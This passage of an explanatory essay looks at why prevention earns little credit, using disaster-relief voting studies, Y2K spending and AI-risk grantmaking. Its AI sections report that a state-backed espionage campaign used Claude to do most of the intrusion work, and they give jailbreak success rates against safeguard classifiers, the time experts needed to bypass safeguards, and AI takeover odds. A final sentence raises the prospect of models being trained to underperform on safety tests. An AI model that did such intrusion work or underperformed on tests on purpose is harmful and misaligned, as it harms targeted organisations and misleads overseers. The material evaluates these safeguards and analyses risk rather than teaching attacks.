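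The county effect accounts for lasting local differences, such as being on a flood plain, and the year effect accounts for national conditions, such as the economy. The estimates therefore depend on how spending changed in one county compared with others. Damage and spending are measured per person on a logarithmic scale.

When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in the county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. The same increase in preparedness spending had no detectable effect, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 0.1.

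Relief was not randomly assigned, so the vote gain could have other causes. Counties that had supported the president's party more strongly in the previous election received more relief. The model controls for past votes, but an administration might also send money to places where it was already gaining support. Relief doesn't always win votes. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, and the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections.

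Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. Collective relief, such as money for clearing debris, earned no votes. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward grants to elevate their own homes.

Projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no votes either, so the years it takes to build something like a flood wall do not seem to explain why presidents miss out on credit. Especially large projects also earned no votes. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard of the projects.

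### How $1 came to be worth $15

The study is also the source of a widely repeated estimate that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of damage. Healy and Malhotra compared each county's damage in the three years before an election with its preparedness spending before the previous two elections. A 1% increase in spending went with a 0.105% reduction in damage. They converted this into dollars as follows:

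- 1% of preparedness spending was $6.7 million.
- 0.105% of the average damage of $47 billion was $49.4 million.
- $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 saved per extra dollar, over a single election cycle.

They then assumed that the savings would continue in later cycles but shrink as the protection wore out. With 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, which compound to 17% and 26% over four years, the total is

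- $7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15.

Statistical uncertainty alone gives the $15 estimate a range of about $3 to $27. The 6% rate of wear comes from a study of American manufacturing, and doubling it to 12% would lower the estimate to about $9.

The conversion into dollars is also questionable. If state and local governments had matched each federal dollar, the saving per dollar spent would be half as large. Healy and Malhotra also applied the 0.105% reduction to damage everywhere, although only 35% of their county records showed any preparedness spending. A 1% increase in spending can't prevent damage in counties that had no spending to increase. If the counties with spending suffered half of the damage, the estimate would fall to about $8.

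Healy and Malhotra warned that the next dollar spent would probably save less than the average one. Their result is decent evidence that preparedness saved more than it cost, but the $15 figure is too uncertain to use in a budget. The National Institute of Building Sciences' estimate of $6 for federal grants is well within the range.

### What voters say they want

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure." Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, objected that their study had measured votes rather than what people wanted. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69% said the government should prioritize prevention, while 20% said relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A second survey in 2023 gave similar results, so the pandemic was probably not the main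 reason people preferred prevention.

The surveys also tested whether people would accept the cost. Respondents rated an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief, or had declined to. Spending more on prevention improved the governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

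People may be more generous in a survey than at the polls, so Gilens and colleagues examined votes on 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums that legislatures put on those ballots. The difference means little, since one more defeat would have lowered the 82% to 73%, and legislators may have chosen favorable moments. Still, the results show that voters will often approve expensive prevention when asked directly.

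Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed both the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, people who learned what their state spent wanted about six times as much for each, so they supported more spending on both without choosing between them. According to The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief, and they remained more willing to fund relief than preparedness.

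In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median person gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino emphasized that this was less than half, while Gilens and colleagues emphasized that it was far more than the government's actual share, about 3% from 1985 to 2010. The second interpretation is more useful for explaining federal budgets, because a government that followed the median answer would spend many times more on preparedness.

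### Whether information raises support

Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents, before they divided the money, that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount for preparedness by about $5 million, from $44 million to $50 million. Telling people about the kinds of relief available had no effect. The Katrina example is extreme, so a more typical one might have persuaded fewer people.

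Bechtel and Mannino also described a dam that would cut flood damage by $20 million on a river that floods once every ten years. They randomly set its price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Average support was only slightly lower at the highest price, about 63 out of 100, than at the lowest, 68, despite the sevenfold difference in price. If the dam saved $20 million in every flood, it would save an average of $2 million a year and pay for itself within seven years even at $14 million, so respondents were right to support it at every price.

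Living through a disaster did not make people more supportive, whether Bechtel and Mannino measured exposure by respondents' own reports or by county damage records. Patience predicted support better. Weller and Jamieson (2023), in *Correcting Myopia*, found a similar effect of information in two public health experiments with more than 3,400 respondents. Evidence that preparedness works increased support even among people who had thought public health programs were ineffective. Both teams measured opinions in surveys, so their results don't show that an information campaign would change an election.

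### Why support may not become votes

The surveys and the election results are compatible if voters rarely learn what their leaders did to prevent disasters. Gilens and colleagues told every respondent about the governor's spending. Real voters would have to notice a new drainage system, know who paid for it, and remember it on election day. Suppose news of prevention spending would persuade 10% of the voters who heard it, but only 1 in 100 hears it. The governor would gain 0.1 percentage points, which is within Healy and Malhotra's margin of error. A referendum avoids this problem because the proposal is printed on the ballot.

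Voters may also favor prevention but care more about other issues. If the government has just paid to replace someone's roof, that person has a strong reason to remember the president, while a flood wall gives thousands of people only a weak one. If legislators underestimate public interest in prevention, they have little reason to publicize it, so voters hear even less about it.

One federal program suggests that publicity might help. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents in the work. The change in Democratic vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points more favorable to the party in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra called this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. A better test would send letters about completed flood work to randomly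 chosen neighborhoods, then compare their votes with those of neighborhoods that received no letters.

In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials should feel "emboldened" to invest in prevention. That advice is reasonable for officials who can make the work visible, but riskier for those whose voters will notice only the tax increase.

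### Why a well-informed voter might still punish prevention

Better information about disasters might not be enough if voters distrust the people spending the money. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which politicians know their own motives but voters do not. The voters are fully rational and know that their leaders spend too little on prevention, but they reelect those leaders anyway and would punish one who spent more.

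A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of mayors are honest and 20% want to give contracts to their friends. Voters can't tell whether the city needs a large levee. Honest mayors propose one when they think it necessary, which is 20% of the time. Corrupt mayors propose one 90% of the time.

| Mayor's decision | Share of all mayors who are honest and decide this | Share who are corrupt and decide this | Chance that this mayor is corrupt |
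|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a large levee | 16% | 18% | 53% |
| Propose nothing | 64% | 2% | 3% |

An unknown challenger has a 20% chance of being corrupt. Voters who mainly want an honest mayor should therefore replace an incumbent who proposes a levee and keep one who does nothing. Honest mayors who want to stay in office will then put off levees the city needs, which makes any mayor who still proposes one look even more suspicious.

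The model shows that prevention can be neglected even when voters aren't foolish, but it is not evidence that distrust is the actual cause. Gilens and colleagues asked about corruption and found that respondents did not consider it an especially good reason to favor relief. They also pointed out that the public supports military spending, which is hard to monitor too. However, their hypothetical governor had simply "increased spending on prevention," so respondents had no particular reason to suspect the governor of favoring friends. If distrust is the obstacle, independent audits of whether a project is needed should increase support for prevention more than further warnings about floods would.

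### Credit inside organizations

Managers can neglect prevention even when they have no voters to please. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and telecommunications. In their account, output depends on how many hours people work and how much each hour produces. Managers can try to raise output by demanding more hours, or by spending time on maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects. The second approach has longer-lasting effects, but it is slow and sometimes fails.

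People under pressure spend less time on improvement. Suppose a team works 50 hours a week, spending 10 on maintenance and 40 making parts at a rate of 10 an hour. If it stops maintenance and uses all 50 hours for production, weekly output rises from 400 parts to 500. If neglect then reduces hourly output by 2% a week, the team still makes more than 400 parts a week for about three months. During that time the manager looks successful and may conclude that the maintenance was unnecessary.

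Later, the machines break down more often and output falls below the target. The manager demands still more production hours, which leaves even less time for repairs. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. The same feedback can work in the other direction, because a team that improves its process gains time to improve it further. Repenning and Sterman saw this much less often.

Companies can discourage prevention by rewarding the people who respond to crises. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning* describes companies that celebrate "the heroes who put out the fires" and overlook people who prevent crises. Someone who restarts a broken production line has an obvious success and a grateful customer, while an engineer who replaced a worn bearing last month can point only to a line that kept running.

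These case studies explain the pattern well, but they don't measure how much prevention helps or hurts a career. Factories could solve part of the problem more easily than governments can, because machines break often enough for a company to calculate a base rate, compare similar production lines, and reward the team whose breakdowns fall. The company would have to track breakdowns for longer than the three months in which neglect looks like success.

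### When the skeptic takes the blame

The year 2000 repairs created the opposite incentive. Quiggin argued that people who recommended waiting for systems to fail before repairing them had little to gain by being right. If anything went wrong, they would be blamed, even if the date had not caused the problem. Those who recommended checking everything were safe, because a quiet New Year would look like proof that the checks had worked.

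Suppose a manager can spend $1 million of the company's money to check a system that has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million failure. The expected loss is only $100,000, so the company should wait. But waiting carries a 1% chance of ending the manager's career and brings no reward if all goes well, so a sensible manager will order the check.

Lawsuits made the imbalance worse. Quiggin thought that American juries had little sympathy for organizations that ignored a known risk, however small, and that any juror could understand the year 2000 problem. After 1 January 2000, nobody sued the organizations that had spent too much. He thought consultants had amplified the alarm and profited from it, but had not created it.

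Quiggin thinks the threat of lawsuits helps explain why English-speaking countries did so much more about Y2K than others. These countries share legal traditions, and warnings spread quickly between them. But Sweden, which is not primarily English-speaking and does not have a common-law system, spent the most in the International Y2K Cooperation Center's adjusted comparison. Fear of lawsuits can therefore be only part of the explanation.

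### What tips the balance

The same official might neglect levees and overspend on computer repairs without being irrational in either case. Four conditions help explain the difference.

| Condition | Neglect is more likely when | Excess is more likely when |
|---|---|---|
| Vividness | Few people can picture the harm | A recent disaster or constant news coverage makes it easy to picture |
| Date | The harm may come long after the decision-maker has left | It is due on a known day, while the decision-maker is still in charge |
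| Liability | Victims have nobody to sue | Victims can sue anyone who ignored a warning |
| Budget | Prevention uses money or time needed for the decision-maker's own targets | Someone else pays |

After September 11, federal preparedness spending shifted from natural disasters toward terrorism, a threat people could picture. Spending on natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the period before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the period before the 2004 election, while firefighting grants, by then mostly related to terrorism, rose from about $0.16 to $3.02. Healy and Malhotra suggested that airport security might be a case of too much prevention, because passengers see it every time they fly.

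Public attention to prevention can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named levees and flood protection among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named them as their top concern. The questions were different, so the real decline was probably smaller.

A vivid disaster can also distort people's sense of what prevention should cost. *Preferences for Prevention* (Andrews and Ryan, 2022) found in an experiment with real payoffs that people assume expensive problems have expensive solutions. That assumption could lead them to accept an inflated budget or to dismiss as inadequate a cheap remedy, such as setting a computer's clock back.

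People have more reason to prevent a failure when they know its date. A flood with a 1% yearly chance has about a 4% chance of arriving during a four-year term, so a mayor who ignores the risk will probably leave office before anyone notices. A manager preparing computers for the Y2K bug in 1998 knew exactly when a mistake would come to light, and would probably still be there to answer for it.

The threat of a lawsuit gives decision-makers a reason to prevent losses that would otherwise fall on others. This can correct neglect, but it leads to excessive caution if courts punish only neglect. Incentives also depend on whether prevention comes out of the decision-maker's own budget. Factory supervisors lose production hours when they stop a machine for maintenance, whereas a regulated company that repaired its computers could often pass the cost on to customers.

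These cases cannot show which condition matters most, because several usually change together. The year 2000 problem was vivid, had a fixed date, exposed organizations to lawsuits and often came with special funding. Comparing similar organizations under different liability laws would help isolate the effect of lawsuits.

Quiggin proposed officially appointing someone to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once appointed a "devil's advocate" to collect evidence against candidates for sainthood. A skeptic could then speak without risking a career. Quiggin also wanted proper evaluations afterward, so that people who overspent would have to answer for it too. Quiggin doubted that both measures together would have stopped governments from spending too much on the year 2000 problem, but thought governments might have spent less and put more of the money into general disaster preparedness.

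## AI safeguards and grants to reduce AI risk

Private funders do not have to win elections, so they can pay for prevention that voters would never notice, but they still have to judge whether it works. Those who want to reduce the risks of AI mainly fund four kinds of work. Researchers study how to *align* AI systems, which means making them reliably pursue what people intend. Engineers build safeguards that stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, for example. Testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Policy groups advise governments and draft laws.

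Criminals and spies already use AI to commit fraud and break into computer networks, so evaluators of grants that address these harms can count cases. But many funders worry most about harms that have never occurred. Nobody is known to have killed large numbers of people with a disease that AI helped to design, and no AI system has permanently taken control from humanity.

The absence of disasters so far is weak evidence about these larger dangers. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives an example in which each of three leading companies runs roughly a 1% risk of AI takeover per month. Even then, the chance of a year without a takeover would be about 70% (0.99³⁶). If the risk were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 99.6%, so a year without a takeover is only about 1.4 times as likely in the much safer case. The group also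 points out that evaluating after the fact is no use when a single failure is irreversible.

### What funders publish about past grants

Funders' reports mostly describe activity. The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants for work on AI and other long-term risks. Its report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers January 2022 to April 2023, when the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, accepted 37.4% of applications, and took a median of 29 days to respond. The fund was quick and fairly selective, but these figures don't measure whether its grants reduced any risk. The public list of grants is also incomplete, because 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report on their grants.

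Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder now called Coefficient Giving, has checked how well its staff predicted the results of grants. According to a summary in *Open Philanthropy*, an index of the blog Astral Codex Ten's coverage of the funder, the predictions had great calibration, but their accuracy was better than chance without being especially impressive. Predictions are well calibrated if things given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. If 60 of 100 grants meet their goals, a funder who predicted 60% for each would be perfectly calibrated, but the predictions wouldn't help it distinguish the grants that will succeed from those that will fail.

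Predicting whether a grantee will meet its goals also doesn't show whether those goals are worth meeting. In an older post, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy wondered whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by shifting AI development to countries with lower safety standards. It was unsure whether achieving many such goals would be good or bad in the long run.

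Smaller programs have published reviews of individual grants. Manifund gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to pass on to promising projects, and Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* describes both the successes and the grants that were a poor fit. One success was Timaeus, an AI safety organization that got its first money from Manifund's experts and larger sums from other funders. Richardson claims credit only for funding Timaeus sooner. That is the right measure if the other funders would have paid anyway, because the early grant then made possible some extra months of work rather than the whole organization.

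Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* has grantees describe their own progress, which encourages favorable accounts. One team received a grant to improve the statistics of medical trials. It made its method about ten million times more efficient and showed it to drug regulators, then switched to AI safety after OpenAI released GPT-4. The switch may have been wise, but the funder could no longer judge the grant by its original goal. A funder that allows such changes can at least ask grantees for a new prediction each time.

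### A spying campaign that used Claude

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes a campaign that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected that September and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to target about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The company investigated for ten days, closed the group's accounts, and alerted the authorities and the affected organizations.

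The questions that reduced the NSA's 54 cases to a handful are just as useful here. Anthropic's monitoring probably added a lot, because the company could see the instructions Claude received, while the targets could see only the intrusions. But some targets might have caught the spies themselves, since the group relied mostly on widely available hacking tools, which security teams know how to look for. Anthropic did not name the targets, so outsiders cannot ask them what their security staff had already noticed.

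Further harm was much more likely than in many of the NSA's cases, since the spies had already succeeded several times. But a state-backed group that loses its accounts can use another company's model or go back to working by hand. Suppose the spies would have tried to break into six more organizations, two of the six would have stopped them without help, and the spies later got into two of the other four by other means. In that case, Anthropic prevented two break-ins, although its report covers about 30 targets.

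The right counterfactual depends on the decision being made. For someone deciding whether to pay for monitoring, the right comparison is between a monitored Claude and an unmonitored one, and the monitored one is safer. A government deciding whether companies should sell such models at all would have to count the danger the models add as well as the harm that monitoring prevents, because without Claude the spies would have needed more people or more time to attack so many organizations.

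### Six weeks of delay, or two to three days

In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. This kind of prevention leaves no record of individual cases. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the industry should slow down enough to handle the next stage of AI safely. It was a sequel to a September essay calling for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

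*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage explaining the pause. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted the six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

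The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought the model behind the estimate slightly understated the effect.

Both sides of that comparison are projections. The group's computer model estimates how much *effective compute* (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) a company needs before AI can replace its programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they prefer to set this level based on how much AI already speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speedup, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend the trend. If AI made programmers 1.5 times as fast and the remainder of 0.5 doubled every six months, programmers would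 be twice as fast after six months and three times as fast after a year.

The group estimates a policy's effect by comparing a projection that includes the policy with a baseline that does not. The estimated delay is the gap between the two projected dates. For the paused training run, the gap is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and the January run can probably use the improvements.

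Other policies have much larger effects in the same model. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the model to estimate how waiting periods would affect when superintelligence arrives. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

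| Policy | Modeled delay | Delay until |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one pretraining run for six weeks | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| The same | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| Wait 60 days | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| Wait 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
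| Limit capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year | Intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) |

The waiting-period figures assume that companies follow the policy throughout. All the rows depend on the same group's modeling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The group's forecasts have moved by much more than three days. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In November, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of the group's forecasters then expected AI to automate AI research in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

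These revisions affect the two-to-three-day estimate less than they seem to, because a change in the baseline moves both projections and leaves the gap between them about the same. The estimate depends much more on how far progress relies on the paused run. If new abilities came almost entirely from bigger pretraining runs, a six-week pause could delay progress by close to six weeks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives a reason to doubt this. A second stage, *reinforcement learning*, teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and Anthropic could continue that work on the models it had.

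Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's figure, since Anthropic gave up roughly six weeks in the race, which would delay the danger by two to three days.

The delay succeeds on Amodei's terms if the weights are harder to steal and the new model is better aligned than they would have been with a November start. Postponing the danger was not its main stated purpose. Outside testers could partly check whether it succeeded by attacking Anthropic's security before and after the six weeks. They would also need to know which improvements Anthropic had already scheduled, since it would have kept working on security during a training run.

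A commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether Anthropic had delayed anything at all, since it might just have finished one pretraining run and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Internal schedules from before the decision would be better evidence than either argument, and the independent evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic could ask to see them.

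The modeled figure also leaves out the chance that other companies will copy the pause. Amodei believes that responsible practices spread when they help a company recruit, and he tells new employees to inform the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. If other companies adopt the same standard, the pause could matter far more than one would expect from the three-day figure. An evaluator could test this by recording now what each company requires before a training run, then asking those that change their rules why.

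### One in a million

A funder who cannot measure an effect may turn to the break-even formula used for airport security. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of $10 trillion. A $10 million grant is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by

- $10 million ÷ $10 trillion = 1 in 1,000,000.

Some grants break even only if they lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. That means removing 1/100,000 of the risk if the estimated probability is 10%, or 1/1,000 if it is 0.1%. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was about $37,000, and a grant of that size would break even if it lowered the probability by about 1 in 270 million.

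Almost any estimate of a project's effect meets this threshold. A funder might be 99.9% sure that a project will achieve nothing, and think that otherwise it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected reduction is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is enough to break even. The threshold is even lower if the loss is given a higher value, as many people would give human extinction.

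The calculation cannot rank grants, because nobody has evidence precise enough to tell a risk reduction of 1 in 500,000 from one of 1 in 5,000. Suppose a funder guesses that three $10 million projects would reduce the risk by 1 in 500,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000. They would return $2, $20 and $200 for every dollar spent. By these figures, all three are worth funding and the last is the best, but that ranking only reflects the funder's guesses.

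A small change in the estimated chance that a project helps can also turn an expected benefit into an expected harm. If a policy grant has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 49% chance of raising it by as much, the expected reduction is two in a million, worth $20 million. If the chances are swapped, the expected harm is $20 million. Open Philanthropy's uncertainty about regulation was surely greater than two percentage points.

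The formula is more useful for rejecting a grant than for approving one. A project that fails the formula's test even when the assumed loss is $10 trillion is a poor way to reduce that risk. To choose among the projects that pass, funders have to compare them on something they can observe.

### What evaluators can measure

Evaluators can try the same attacks on the same model with and without a safeguard, so they can see directly what would have happened without it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested software that monitors conversations with Claude and blocks dangerous ones. They used 10,000 computer-generated *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards. The software cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attempts that would have worked. It also raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused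 by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to computing costs. Few programs against rare disasters have data this good on both benefits and drawbacks.

Determined people test a safeguard harder than computer-generated prompts do. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system. In about 3,700 hours of attempts by 339 people, four people passed all eight levels. A later version did better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described over 1,700 hours of attacks, and Anthropic reported that about 198,000 attempts had revealed one high-risk weakness. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The testers and rules differed, so the two results do not show exactly how much the safeguard improved.

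Evaluators can also compare models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the later one's, though they defeated the safeguards of every system they tested. The roughly fortyfold increase in time is good evidence that work on safeguards can make them harder to defeat, but it can't show how much any particular grant contributed.

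Like covert tests at airports, these tests can't show how many people will try, or how many of them could finish a weapon with the help they got. Attackers may also move to a model with weaker safeguards. A company could learn more by introducing a new safeguard for a random half of its accounts and counting confirmed misuse in both halves, as long as it can recognize people who open several accounts. It should not run that experiment with safeguards against mass killing, because leaving half the accounts unprotected would be reckless.

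Comparisons between companies are harder for policies such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. An evaluator could check whether the company's progress slows relative to its rivals', but would need a reliable measure of progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, but pointed out that loss does not capture the reinforcement learning stage. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warned in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could game this measure. They gave the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but score badly at predicting ordinary text.

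Written predictions take fewer resources than the other tools. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo and others, included dated forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the forecasts for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they later raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but the forecasts were specific enough for readers to check the grading.

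A funder can also judge a grant against predictions made beforehand. Before paying a team to strengthen a safeguard, it might predict that testers will need 20 hours to defeat the safeguard a year later with the grant, and eight hours without it. If the funder makes the grant and testers need nine hours, the grant probably added little, even if the team published many papers.

Following up rejected applicants can help check the second of those numbers. The Long-Term Future Fund funded 327 applications and, judging by its acceptance rate, turned down roughly 550. It could compare applicants who narrowly missed funding with those who narrowly received it, looking at how many in each group were still working on AI safety two years later and what they had produced. Applicants near the cutoff should be fairly similar, so this would be a decent quasi-experiment. It would measure the effect of grants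 on careers and research, which is still several steps removed from their effect on AI risk.

### Is AI like the year 2000 problem?

People who worry about AI sometimes cite the year 2000 repairs as a precedent. Experts warned of a technical danger, tests confirmed it, and companies and governments around the world fixed it in time. The public then decided that there had never been a danger, and those who cite the precedent expect the same reaction if work to make AI safe succeeds. Skeptics use the same events to argue that experts exaggerate computer disasters and that consultants profit from the alarm. Both sides make assumptions about how much damage would have occurred without the repairs, a question that Quiggin and his critics never settled.

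In *New Initials, Old Issues*, the historian Zachary Loeb (2026) agrees that people dealt with the Y2K problem successfully, but thinks the talk of doomsday distracts from what the problem revealed. Official American standards of the late 1960s and early 1970s allowed two-digit years. The computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" about the practice in 1971, and in 1979 he warned that programs might fail in 2000. By the time most people listened, power, banking and telephone networks all depended on these programs.

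Loeb asks which of today's harmless-looking technical standards could cause trouble in thirty years, and how far people who avoid AI will come to depend on it anyway. Banks, telephone companies and the oil and gas industry are already adopting AI. This part of the comparison with the year 2000 problem holds up well, and an evaluator can measure the dependence. A hospital or power company could list the tasks for which it relies on AI, switch the AI off for a day in a controlled drill, and record what stops working. Knowing about this dependence does not make the larger dangers less likely, and Loeb accepts that we cannot learn from the year 2000 problem whether AI will end the world.

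The Y2K comparison is a limited guide to those dangers because AI has no fixed deadline. Programmers in 1998 knew the date when their systems would fail, so managers knew when to finish and everyone knew when to check the results. Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding, by contrast, moved by more than a year in a single quarter. AI also has no equivalent of January 1, 2000, after which a funder could declare the danger over.

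Y2K programmers also knew how to fix the bug and could set a clock forward to confirm that the fix worked. Nobody has an equivalent fix for a misaligned AI system, and testers cannot advance a model's abilities to see how its successor will behave. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, and believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

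Finally, safeguard tests go out of date, so a funder who pays for one has to budget for repeating it. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a safeguard that held for seven hours on one model may fail much sooner on the next. By contrast, a payroll program that could handle the year 2000 in June 1999 could usually still handle it in December. A date fault also behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing for it, but an AI model might not. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might train models to underperform on tests that would trigger tighter limits, and proposes that auditors look for signs of this.
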